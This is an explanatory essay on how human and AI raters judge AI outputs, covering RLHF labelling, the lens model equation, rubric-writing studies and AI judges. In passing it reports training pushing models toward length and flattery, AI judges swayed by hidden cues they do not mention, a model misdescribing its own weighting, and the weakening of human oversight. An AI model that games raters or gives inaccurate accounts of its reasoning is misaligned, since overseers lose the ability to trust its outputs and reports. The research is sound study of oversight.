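# Which parts of judging AI outputs human overseers do well

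## Rating AI outputs, and two traditions that study how people judge

Companies that build AI systems rely on people, whom they usually call raters or labelers, to judge what the systems produce. A rater reads a chatbot's answer, a summary or the log of an AI agent's task, and then might choose the better of two answers, give a score out of five or mark the output as unsafe. Developers use these judgments to train models, test them and monitor them in use. Psychologists have studied for some seventy years how doctors, parole boards and admissions committees make judgments of much the same form, and have found that people do some parts of the job well and other parts quite badly.

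### How verdicts enter AI development

The training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, illustrates the basic method of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate them. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts, as a single number, how much the contractors would like a given answer to a prompt. In the last step, which involved no people, the language model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model to produce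 answers that scored higher.

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the chosen answer is often not a correct one, only better than the alternatives on the screen, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong.

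Labelers also judged the finished model. They preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. Labelers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of 40 particular people. But the evaluation, like the training, relied on labelers' preferences.

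Raters give verdicts in several formats. They may score a single answer from 1 to 5, or place a pair on a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-step scale with no middle option, to rule out ties. They then discarded most of the detail, because they needed only the winning answer to train the reward model. Ordinary users also give verdicts, through thumbs-up buttons and public sites such as Arena, where visitors compare two models' answers.

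AI models now do much of this rating. According to Lambert, the mix of human and AI feedback behind the latest models is unknown, and the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Much recent work uses a *rubric*, a list of things that a good answer should contain or avoid, and has an AI rater check each line. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum, Σ w_k · s_k, where s_k is the answer's score on line k and w_k is the weight of that line. When people write the rubric, they still judge what makes an answer good, but they do so before the answer exists.

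Monitoring follows a similar pattern. Developers typically use one advanced AI agent to watch another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. People get involved near the end, when something looks suspicious. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, AISI expects that a human will need to confirm any costly step that follows an automated alarm. It also worries that this person's attention may lapse, since nearly everything an auditor sees will be fine.

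### Why the judging gets harder

Each generation of models produces longer and more complex outputs, but raters don't gain time or knowledge to match. AISI gives the example of a rater who reads a program and cannot tell from the text whether it will run. Raters then judge by what they can see, and training rewards answers that look good. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, describe the human overseer as "fast becoming the weak link".

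People can already be less accurate than an AI rater on ordinary tasks. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check single factual sentences from a Google model's answers, using anything on the web. They were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI rater with a search engine. These people came from a general online pool and had no special training in fact-checking, so the result is weak evidence of how experts would do. However, people like them supply a good deal of rating data.

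*Scalable oversight* refers to attempts to supervise AI systems whose outputs people cannot reliably judge unaided. (Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight", since "scalable" can also mean able to handle many items.) One method gives the rater an AI assistant that finds evidence or points out flaws. In another, two strong models argue opposite sides and a person decides which one won. The general idea, according to AISI, is to reduce hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. This works only if someone knows which problems those are. The question is pressing because the other supports of oversight also look weak. AISI interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the literature for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, and concluded that current methods rest on foundations "likely to erode".

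### Two older traditions

The psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed that people perceive things they cannot observe directly by using *cues*, observable features that are more or less reliable signs of a hidden property, the *criterion*. A banana's colour, for example, is a good cue to whether it is ripe, but its sticker is a useless one. Brunswik pictured the cues as a lens because information about the object is spread across many of them and the observer combines it into one impression. In the 1960s other psychologists turned this lens model into a statistical method for working out why a judge's verdicts do or don't match the criterion. For a rater of AI outputs, the cues are things like a cited source, a confident tone or length, and the criterion is the output's true quality, such as whether the answer is correct.

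The second tradition began with a 1954 book by the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared how well clinicians and formulas predict the same outcome from the same information. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of combining that information. In *clinical combination*, a person considers the evidence, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and reaches a verdict. In *mechanical combination*, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the verdict. "Clinical" applies outside clinics too, so a loan officer who goes by overall impression is combining clinically. Formulas have usually done better, by about 10% on average in the meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*.

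Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, separate collecting information from combining it. "Clinical" and "statistical" name ways of combining data, whatever its source, so that result does not mean people have nothing to contribute. In one study they cite, pathologists rated biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease on nine features and also rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula applied to the pathologists' own nine ratings had a modest relation to survival, so the pathologists had seen something useful in the slides that their overall ratings did not reflect.

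Dawes and colleagues admit that the separation isn't perfect. Nearly every number in a formula began as someone's reading of something, and it can be unclear where reading stops and combining starts. For example, a rater's note that an answer "sounds like a good doctor" could be a cue or already most of a verdict.

### Five parts of one judgment

Collecting and combining each involve more than one skill, as an example shows. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen their 71-year-old father can take for a sore knee. They add that he has had most of a packet since breakfast and it still hurts. The chatbot replies in four tidy paragraphs. It gives the usual limit for use without a doctor's advice, 1,200 mg a day, suggests taking the tablets with food, warns of stomach bleeding and links to a health-service page. A rater has to score the reply.

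The rater must first *choose which cues to look at*, such as the dose, the warnings, the link, the length or the friendly tone. For HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations for testing AI models, physicians made this choice in advance by writing rubrics. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applies those rubrics to the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results, with a median of 12 criteria per question. About 30% of the criteria describe content that an answer should avoid. Some criteria concern accuracy, and others concern completeness, meaning the steps, caveats and danger signs that a physician would expect a patient to hear about.

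The next step is *reading each cue*. The rater has to decide, for example, whether 1,200 mg is the right limit and whether a passing mention of "stomach upset" counts as a warning about bleeding. Each of these small judgments has its own error rate, and checking the dose takes either medical knowledge or a search.

*Weighting the cues* means deciding how much each should count, since a wrong dose matters more than a missing link. HealthBench gives each criterion between −10 and 10 points, adds up the points for the criteria an answer meets and divides by the maximum possible. Suppose a painkiller rubric gives 8 points for the correct limit, 5 for the bleeding warning and 3 for advice to see a doctor if the pain persists. The reply meets the first two criteria, so it earns 13 of 16 points, or 81%. Scoring by a fixed formula like this is called mechanical combination, while a rater who reads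 the reply and thinks "pretty good, four out of five" has combined the cues clinically.

The rater must also *apply one standard throughout*. The same reply deserves the same score whether it comes third or three-hundredth, and whether it follows a run of terrible replies or excellent ones. A formula does this automatically, but it is hard for a person at working speed. The fact-checkers in the study by Jain and colleagues averaged about 25 ratings an hour.

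The remaining part of judging is *spotting exceptions*. The father has had most of a packet since breakfast. He may have taken an overdose, and a good reply would send him for urgent help before discussing his knee. The rubric has no line for this because whoever wrote it was thinking about dosage questions, so the score stays at 81%. An attentive person would rightly score the reply close to zero.

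A rater collects information by choosing cues and reading them, and combines it by weighting the cues and keeping to one standard. Spotting exceptions involves both collecting and combining, since the rater has to notice a fact that nobody listed and then let it outweigh everything else.

### The missing criterion, and outputs that react

In the older studies, researchers could measure a judge's accuracy against a known outcome, such as how long the patients with Hodgkin's disease lived or how well graduate students went on to do. Ratings of AI outputs often can't be checked this way. Mathematics and code are the standard exceptions, since a program can compare an answer with a known solution. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) contrasts them with open-ended tasks, for which developers have turned to rubrics and AI judges.

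Medical answers fall in between. The father's reply will have good or bad consequences, but nobody will observe them, and the nearest substitute is the opinion of physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, looked at 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had decided whether a reply met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. The identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so differences in how harshly physicians graded were not the main cause. The criterion explained 15.8%, and neither factor explained the remaining 81.8%. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and disagreed about borderline ones, but that is partly because the study measured quality by the same physicians' votes.

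Missing information may cause some of the disagreement. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, whereas real medical uncertainty made no difference. But missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variation, so most of the disagreement would remain even with better-written test cases.

Without a criterion to check judgments against, researchers tend to treat agreement as accuracy. *Does the Citation Matter?* reports that the AI model GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another (0.707 against 0.681, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). This is a good reason to use the model as a grader, but it doesn't show that the model judges medicine better than physicians do, because both figures measure agreement with physicians, who could share a mistake.

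Some questions, such as whether a reply to a worried son or daughter should have been gentler, may have no criterion apart from what people want. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) holds that such value judgments need grounding in human opinion, especially in unfamiliar situations. Because the raters' verdicts partly make up the standard for these questions, it is unclear what it would mean for all the raters to be wrong, but we can still check whether a rater is consistent.

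This affects how far the recent experiments generalize. Shi and colleagues compared human and AI raters only on datasets where at least 90% of the labels were reliable, backed by experts or curated answer keys. Jain and colleagues scored their raters against the labels of other, more careful human raters. Both choices are sensible, and it's hard to see how else to measure accuracy. But the measurements come from tasks with an answer key, and applying them to tasks without one takes an extra inference.

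The other difference is that AI outputs change in response to how they are judged. A tumour doesn't change because a pathologist has looked at it. People do change their behaviour a little. Dawes and colleagues mention that when psychologists at Oregon told potential applicants the formula they used to screen candidates for graduate study, fewer people paid the $25 fee to apply. A language model changes far more, because training on raters' verdicts moves it towards whatever the raters reward, which can include length and flattery.

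## The lens model equation: splitting a judge's accuracy into parts

Two raters can be equally inaccurate for different reasons. One may rely on the wrong features of an answer, while the other relies on the right ones but scores inconsistently. In 1964, psychologists working with Brunswik's lens model published an equation that separates these faults from each other and from a third possible cause, evidence too weak for anyone to judge well.

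*Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the data the method needs with a 1955 study by the psychologist Kenneth Hammond. Ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to Rorschach inkblots, and Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The correlation between a judge's verdicts and the criterion, here the test scores, is the judge's *achievement*, written r_a. It is 1 when the two rise and fall exactly in step and 0 when they are unrelated. The median clinician reached .47, but that number alone doesn't explain why the clinicians fell short of 1. They may have used the four features badly, or the features may contain little information about IQ.

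### Two regressions on the same cues

To find out, an analyst fits two linear regressions. One predicts the judge's verdicts, Y_s, from the cues X_1 to X_k:

Y_s = b_s1·X_1 + … + b_sk·X_k + e_s

The other predicts the criterion, Y_e, from the same cues:

Y_e = b_e1·X_1 + … + b_ek·X_k + e_e

The letter s stands for the subject who judges and e for the environment. Each b is a weight, and the regression chooses the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible. The weights in the upper equation describe how much each cue moves the judge, whether or not the judge realises it. Those in the lower one describe how much each cue ought to count. The errors e_s and e_e are whatever the weighted sums fail to predict. If we write Ŷ_s and Ŷ_e for the predictions without the errors, we can define four more correlations:

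- *Predictability*, R_e, is the correlation between the criterion and its prediction Ŷ_e. It measures how much the cues, added up in the best way, can reveal about the truth.
- *Consistency*, R_s, is the correlation between the verdicts and their prediction Ŷ_s. It measures how closely the judge sticks to the judge's own linear rule.
- *Matching*, G, is the correlation between the two predictions. It is high when the judge's weights lead to the same ordering of cases as the best weights do.
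- The *unmodelled component*, C, is the correlation between the two errors. It is positive if the cases that the judge rates higher than usual, given their cues, also turn out better than their cues suggest.

To get from these to achievement, first rescale the verdicts and the criterion so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. No correlation changes, and r_a is now simply the covariance of Y_e and Y_s. Then split each variable into its prediction and its error:

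r_a = cov(Ŷ_e + e_e, Ŷ_s + e_s)

= cov(Ŷ_e, Ŷ_s) + cov(Ŷ_e, e_s) + cov(e_e, Ŷ_s) + cov(e_e, e_s)

The two middle terms are zero. If a regression's errors still correlated with one of the cues, a different weight for that cue would have made the errors smaller, so the best-fitting weights leave errors that correlate with none of them. Ŷ_e and Ŷ_s are both just weighted sums of cues, so the errors don't correlate with them either. (This is why both regressions must use the same cues.)

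A covariance equals a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. The criterion has a variance of 1 and the regression explains a share R_e² of it, so Ŷ_e has a standard deviation of R_e and the error e_e has one of √(1 − R_e²). The same holds on the judge's side with R_s. Substituting these gives the lens model equation:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

The lens model equation is an identity, so it holds for any data to which someone fits the two regressions. It holds even if people don't think in weighted sums, but R_s will then be lower and the error will include more of their behaviour.

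Because G, R_e and R_s multiply, a low value of any one of them limits achievement however high the other two are. A low R_e is not the judge's fault. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) includes a study of four weather forecasters, whose achievement was .96 for temperature but only .71 to .74 for rain and snow. Presumably this was because rain is harder to predict from the same sort of data, not because the forecasters were less skilled at it. In the study of Hodgkin's disease, by contrast, the three pathologists' achievement was almost exactly zero, even though a formula based on their own readings of the slides predicted survival to some extent. R_e was therefore above zero, and the low achievement came from how the pathologists used what they had seen.

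The C term covers everything a judge gets right that the weighted sums miss, but its effect is usually small. If R_e and R_s are both around .8, the two square roots multiply to about .36, so even a C of .5 would add only about .18 to achievement. The term matters most where linear formulas fit badly.

### Typical values

In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) reviewed five decades of lens-model studies. They started with about 200 works and kept the 78 that reported full or nearly full statistics. These covered 259 *task environments*, each a single judging task under one set of conditions. The average environment had 19 judges who made 88 judgments each, and the studies included almost 320,000 judgments in total.

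| | Mean | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement, r_a | .55 | .57 | −.06 | 1.00 |
| Matching, G | .81 | .91 | −.01 | 1.00 |
| Predictability, R_e | .79 | .81 | .00 | 1.00 |
| Consistency, R_s | .80 | .83 | .29 | 1.00 |
| Unmodelled component, C | .05 | .00 | −.11 | 1.00 |

These figures come from the 2007 working paper. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers a slightly different set, 249 environments from 86 papers, so its averages may differ a little.

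On average, people judge fairly well, but their achievement varies widely. Achievement depended more on the judges than on the difficulty of the task. Across environments, it correlated .77 with matching and .52 with consistency, but only .40 with predictability. Matching and consistency were about as high in noisy environments as in predictable ones.

I would be wary of carrying the averages straight over to people who rate AI outputs.

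About four fifths of the environments were laboratory tasks, and well over half had only two or three cues, whereas a chatbot's answer has dozens. In most environments the judges could learn the task over many trials, and mean achievement was .44 in those where they could not. The low average for C is partly an assumption, because many experimental papers gave no value and Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for those.

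The 2013 meta-analysis by Kaufmann and colleagues excluded every study in which judges received feedback, on the grounds that professionals seldom get any in ordinary life. Mean achievement across the remaining 49 tasks was .39, or .45 after correcting for study artifacts, chiefly measurement error. Noise in the criterion lowers the correlation even for a perfect judge, so scoring raters against imperfect labels will somewhat underestimate their accuracy.

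### What improving each part would gain

Putting the means from the 2007 paper into the equation gives

.81 × .79 × .80 + .05 × √(1 − .79²) × √(1 − .80²) = .51 + .02 = .53

If this average judge became perfectly consistent but kept the same weights, R_s would be 1, the C term would vanish, and achievement would be .81 × .79 = .64. The judge would lose .02 of unmodelled insight and gain .13 from consistency. If the judge instead had perfect weights but was no more consistent than before, achievement would be .79 × .80 + .02 = .65. With both improvements, achievement would be .79, which is R_e. To do better, the judge would need better cues or a better way of combining them than a weighted sum.

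Putting the averages into the equation gives .53, while the reported mean is .55, because a product of averages is not generally the average of the products. For example, if G and R_s are both 1 on one task and both .6 on another, each averages .8, and .8 × .8 is .64. But the products for the two tasks are 1 and .36, which average .68. The real data have a similar gap because environments with high matching also tended to have high consistency. A few environments with a very large C may add to the gap.

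It is tempting to conclude that weights and consistency matter about equally, since fixing either brings the average judge to about .65. But the result changes with the choice of starting values:

| Starting values | As they are | Perfect consistency | Perfect matching | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means, all environments | .53 | .64 | .65 | .79 |
| Medians, all environments | .61 | .74 | .67 | .81 |
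| Means, no chance to learn | .43 | .50 | .59 | .72 |

At the median values, improving consistency would help more, because matching is already .91. Among judges who had no chance to learn the task, matching is a much bigger problem than consistency. Raters of AI outputs rarely find out whether they were right, so the bottom row probably fits them best. Still, it would be better for an overseer to measure the raters than to guess from the literature.

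### Running the analysis on AI ratings

Suppose an overseer wants to examine people who score a chatbot's factual answers from 0 to 10. The overseer needs a few hundred answers whose accuracy experts have already measured, for example as the share of claims that are correct. Each rater scores all the answers without seeing the experts' results. Someone else, who hasn't seen the scores, records the cues for each answer, such as its length, its tone, the number of sources it cites and whether those sources support the claims.

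The overseer then fits a separate regression of verdicts on cues for each rater. Pooling the raters would average out their individual inconsistencies and make them look more consistent than any of them is. Each rater also needs to judge many answers, because a regression can fit noise, especially when there are few answers. With ten cues unrelated to the verdicts and 50 answers, the expected R² is 10/49, which gives an apparent R of about .45. With 300 answers, the apparent R is about .18. Estimating the weights on some of the answers and checking them on the rest helps guard against this, although the lens model equation then holds only approximately.

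Suppose that R_e is .80, C is zero, and two raters both have an achievement of .46, so an overseer who looked only at accuracy would treat them alike. Anna has a G of .95 and an R_s of .60, while Ben has a G of .60 and an R_s of .95. Anna weighs the cues almost ideally but applies her own standard erratically. A formula that copied her weights would reach .95 × .80 = .76, so the overseer should use that formula or average several of her ratings of each answer. Neither would help Ben much, because a formula that copied his weights would reach only .48. He needs to learn which cues go with accuracy. Karelaia and Hogarth found that this kind of information helped judges more than being told whether each verdict was right.

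R_s can also be low because the rater follows a strict rule that a weighted sum can't reproduce, such as giving zero to any answer with a dangerous error and otherwise adding up its merits. To tell this apart from carelessness, the overseer can include some answers twice. If the rater gives them the same score both times but R_s is still low, the rater is following a rule that doesn't fit the form of the regression.

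If R_e is low, retraining or replacing the raters won't help much as long as they rely on the same cues. The overseer has to give them better evidence, such as a search tool or the result of running the code. A clearly positive C is a reason to keep the rater involved and to ask what the rater noticed. If the rater can name it, the overseer can add it to the list of cues for the next round.

### Language models as judges

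Researchers have begun to apply the lens model to AI judges. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) asked whether language models weigh evidence as an institution does. They took 1,000 European Court of Human Rights decisions on the right to a fair trial, half of which found a violation, and had a language model code each case on 45 yes-or-no cues. Ten language models then decided the same cases. Weller and Barkett fitted one regression to the court's decisions and one to each model's, and compared the weights by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two sets of weights are proportional, 0 when unrelated and −1 when opposed. If the cues are standardised and uncorrelated, the cosine equals G. If they are correlated, quite different weights can produce nearly the same verdicts, so G can be high while the cosine is low.

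The models' accuracy ranged from −.21 to .84, and neither price nor general benchmark scores predicted which would do well. Across models and prompts, accuracy had a correlation of .85 with how similar a model's weights were to the court's. When the prompt described which cues the court treated as strong, moderate or weak, the accuracy of the worst model, GPT-5.4-nano, rose by .91. But when Weller and Barkett showed models how their own weights differed from the court's, Grok 4.1 Fast, which had started among the best, got considerably worse.

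Their other test used 1,000 German consumer credit cases. On a balanced set, five models agreed with the recorded credit ratings 44% to 54% of the time, compared with 71.5% for a regression on the cues. The models' own decisions were easy to predict from the cues. Given one applicant that a model had approved and one that it had refused, a regression would rank them correctly more than 90% of the time. In lens-model terms, these judges were highly consistent but badly matched, much like Ben, so averaging repeated runs would not have fixed the mismatch. Describing the bank's weights in the prompt helped only slightly. The models gave more weight to ordinary financial cues such as the applicant's checking account, but most gave less to whether the applicant was a foreign worker, which the bank had counted. That may be a good thing, since the criterion in both tests was an institution's past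 decisions, which can be wrong.

The credit study also gives a reason not to rely on a judge's own account of how it decides. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, but its decisions showed that it gave the attribute little weight.

An analyst can infer how a human judge uses cues only from the judge's verdicts. A language model's internal states can be inspected directly, and *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) uses this to divide the judge's side of the lens into two steps. The model first encodes a text's cues in its internal state, then turns that state into an answer. Laubrock tested six openly available models, before and after the *post-training* that turns a text predictor into an assistant, on whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated the two kinds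 of text well, but the models' own answers separated them poorly and often ranked them the wrong way round. A general bias against answering "AI" can't explain the reversed rankings, since it would affect all the texts alike. The models encoded the information but misused it, and post-training made their answers worse on average.

On another task, judging whether negated statements are true, post-training had the opposite effect and fixed answers that several of the original models had got wrong. Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news texts to a model's training data, which improved its answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but inverted them on chat messages. So a correction that improves matching on one kind of output can ruin it on another, and an overseer would need to measure G again for each kind.

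*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) reports a similar gap from behaviour alone. Its benchmark of 500 scenarios measures whether a model can identify a cue when asked about it directly and, separately, how much the cue affects the model's judgment. Among the 13 language models tested, those that recognised the same evidence relied on it to very different degrees. Showing that an AI rater can spot a fabricated source therefore doesn't establish that it will give a lower score because of one.

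### What the equation can miss

The full equation needs a criterion, which many ratings of AI outputs lack. Without one, an overseer can still regress the rater's verdicts on the cues to get the rater's weights and R_s. These can show that a rater rewards length, for example, but not whether longer answers are better.

Correlations also don't measure the overall level of the verdicts. A rater who scores every answer three points too high has the same r_a as one who scores them all correctly, but would let many more bad answers past a fixed threshold. In the credit study, DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, a difference that comparing their weights would not reveal. Karelaia and Hogarth add that the method in effect treats errors in both directions as equally bad. For safety ratings that is usually wrong, since passing a dangerous answer tends to do more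 harm than rejecting a harmless one.

The regressions use one fixed set of weights for all cases. Brunswik thought that people often swap one cue for another, depending on what is available, and Karelaia and Hogarth concede that the standard method can't capture this. A rater might check the sources when an answer has them and judge it by its internal logic when it doesn't. This may be an excellent strategy, but the regression will give it moderate weights and a low R_s.

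The equation also cannot show directly whether the analyst listed the right cues. *The Judge Who Never Admits (2026)* describes experiments that added superficial information, such as an answer's supposed source or date, to comparisons of two answers. AI judges often changed their verdicts, typically without mentioning the added information. If an analyst had left that information off the list of cues, its influence would have looked like inconsistency in the judge.

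C is hard to interpret because it also picks up any omitted cue that is related to the truth. Suppose a rater clicks on every link and marks down answers whose links are dead. If the analyst didn't record dead links, C will be positive, and the rater will seem to have an intuition that no formula could match, even though a formula that included dead links would do as well. Karelaia and Hogarth found a mean C of .13 when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, compared with .03 when experimenters supplied the values. They suspect that the judges were using information the researchers hadn't included. C can also be positive without any insight. If the experts who set the criterion and the rater being tested both favor confident prose, and confidence isn't listed as a cue, their shared bias will raise both C and achievement.

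## Choosing which features of an output matter

Somebody has to choose the cues that go into the lens model equation. Two psychologists who helped show that formulas beat experts also thought that people should make this choice. In a 1979 paper, Robyn Dawes argued that people are good at picking out the features that matter and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, but bad at combining them. A person grading chatbot answers would know that an invented source is a bad sign and a correct dose limit a good one, but might still combine the two into an inaccurate overall score. Part of the evidence was that formulas whose variables and signs had been chosen by a person predicted better than clinicians even with equal or random weights, as long as every sign was right.

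In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) described the proper human role as that of a scientist, who discovers new cues and devises better ways to combine them. Goldberg limited this description to cases where good information about outcomes exists, which it often does not for AI outputs, and added that people's success in the role "must be evaluated empirically". Goldberg's experiment could not test this, because all 29 psychologists worked from the same 11 test scores.

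In the lens model, the choice of cues sets R_e, the limit on how well any weighted sum of those cues can predict what is being judged. Suppose two cues correlate .5 and .4 with the accuracy of an answer and are unrelated to each other. R_e² is then .5² + .4² = .41, so R_e is .64. A third unrelated cue with a correlation of .4 raises R_e to .75. If the third cue mostly repeats the other two, it adds much less.

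### Given cues and found cues

The meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth allows a rough test of the claim. In some tasks the experimenter handed judges the value of every cue. In others the judges had to infer the values, and often had to work out for themselves what to look at. If people are good at finding cues, they should do comparatively well when they have to find them. In tasks with more than three cues, they did:

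| Tasks with more than three cues | Experimenter supplied the cues | Judges found or inferred them |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 67 | 27 |
| Achievement, r_a | .46 | .62 |
| Matching, G | .67 | .80 |
| Consistency, R_s | .83 | .75 |

Judges who found their own cues applied them less consistently but weighted them better. Across tasks of all sizes, the difference in achievement shrank to .60 against .55 and was not statistically significant. C was also higher for found cues (.13 against .03), probably because judges used information missing from the researchers' lists. It was similarly higher for experts than for novices (.17 against .03).

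This supports the claim but falls well short of proving it, because nobody gave judges the same task in both forms. The lens model equation gives a rough idea of how much the tasks themselves differed. If both groups of tasks had the average predictability of .79, then with the values of G and R_s in the table, and with C at .03 and .13, achievement would be about .45 for supplied cues and .53 for found ones. That difference of .08 is only half of the observed gap of .16. Much of the rest probably arose because the tasks with found cues were easier to predict, though averaging over tasks also distorts the calculation a little.

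All 48 field studies had more than three cues, and cues in the field tend to overlap, so a judge who misses one can use another. If the found-cue tasks were more often field tasks, as seems likely, some of the judges' success came from this overlap. The found-cue category also combines noticing that a cue matters with reading its value correctly, and a person could be good at only one of these.

### How people write rubrics

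Rubrics offer a more direct test, since writing one means naming cues and saying whether each counts for or against an output. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the largest medical example. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) reports that 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries developed 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. In the large subset used in *Does the Citation Matter?*, 85% of the criteria were each written by physicians for a single conversation. The rest came from a shared set of consensus criteria, such as whether a reply asks for missing context or refers emergencies to hospital. Rubrics had 2 to 48 items.

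Most of the conversations are synthetic, and Liu and Liu warn that they may lack the odd phrasing, changes of subject and unexpected worries of real patients. Rare diseases make up less than 5% of the disease mentions. So the physicians were good at saying what mattered in situations someone had already anticipated, which is somewhat easier than the task Goldberg's scientist faces.

Borgohain and Mariathas measured disagreement among physicians about whether a reply meets a consensus criterion. Their figures don't show whether that criterion belongs on the list of criteria, or what the list leaves out.

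Other projects test the list itself. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two annotators each see only the user's request, not any answers, and write 2 to 10 yes-or-no questions that a good answer must satisfy. They include requirements the user never stated, such as rest breaks and accessible routes in a walking tour for elderly people. A senior reviewer then merges the two lists, keeps the consensus items, and removes overlaps and contradictions.

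In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) studied an AI system that turns recordings of medical appointments into notes. A clinician compared three to five notes on the same appointment, picked the best and the worst, and only then wrote the criteria for a rubric. An AI rater used the rubric to score each of those two notes three times. The rubric passed if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score.

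Clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 passed. The rest, nearly half, didn't reliably reproduce the choice between two extremes made by the clinician who wrote them. The AI rater may have caused some of these failures, and some pairs of notes were so alike that one reviewer saw no meaningful difference between them. But the clinicians also found certain judgments hard to put into words, including how well a note conveyed a patient's emotions, which suggests that people can notice a quality in an output without being able to write a criterion for it.

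### Expert-written and model-written criteria

If people are good at naming cues, rubrics written by people should work better than rubrics written by AI models. Zhang and colleagues tested this by keeping the AI judge the same and changing only the source of the rubric. Each judge saw 1,147 pairs of answers and had to pick the answer in each pair that people had preferred.

| AI judge | No rubric | Rubric by the model | Rubric by people |
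|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Some judges did worse than chance because Zhang and colleagues had picked pairs that would mislead them. In many pairs the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long as the better one, better formatted or more confident. The gap of 22 to 28 points was therefore measured on hard cases and would presumably be smaller on ordinary ones. People also supplied the preferences that counted as correct, so a human rubric may have scored well partly because its writers shared those people's tastes. But the writers hadn't seen the answers, and a gap this large is hard to attribute to taste.

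The models' lists omitted many of the human criteria and included many irrelevant ones. The five methods that Zhang and colleagues examined recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria from every method matched nothing on the human list.

Some of the models' criteria favored the worse reply. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required a reply to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so a reply that made up a rate of 3% passed and one that asked for the rate failed. On safety questions, judges using model-written rubrics were right 25% to 39% of the time, compared with 89% to 95% for judges using human-written ones.

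Stronger models have come out since these tests, but in the tests themselves newer models did little better than older ones. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) later tested GPT-5.4 on the same pairs in *Support Vector Rubrics*, and it reached 60.3% with its own rubrics. *RubricRAG* (2026) finds a similar weakness on HealthBench, where models captured the general intent of a rubric but missed the detailed clinical criteria. Giving a model human rubrics for similar questions brought its rubrics closer to the physicians' in wording, but not necessarily in meaning.

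The medical notes are the main counterevidence. Shah and colleagues had OpenAI's model o3 write one rubric per case and compared how different rubrics ranked the same ten notes, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. For the first four versions of the note-taking system, two clinicians' rubrics agreed more with each other (.47 to .57) than with o3's (.34 to .44). For the last three versions, o3's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' (.42 to .46) at least about as much as the clinicians' agreed with each other (.38 to .43). A clinician's rubric cost about $29.50 and o3's about 2 cents.

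Shah and colleagues, several of whom work for the company that makes the system, attribute this partly to the notes becoming uniformly good and hard to rank, and partly to better rubrics from o3. The second explanation is puzzling, because o3 seems to have written only one set of rubrics for all seven versions. More likely, the notes changed in a way that suited o3's criteria.

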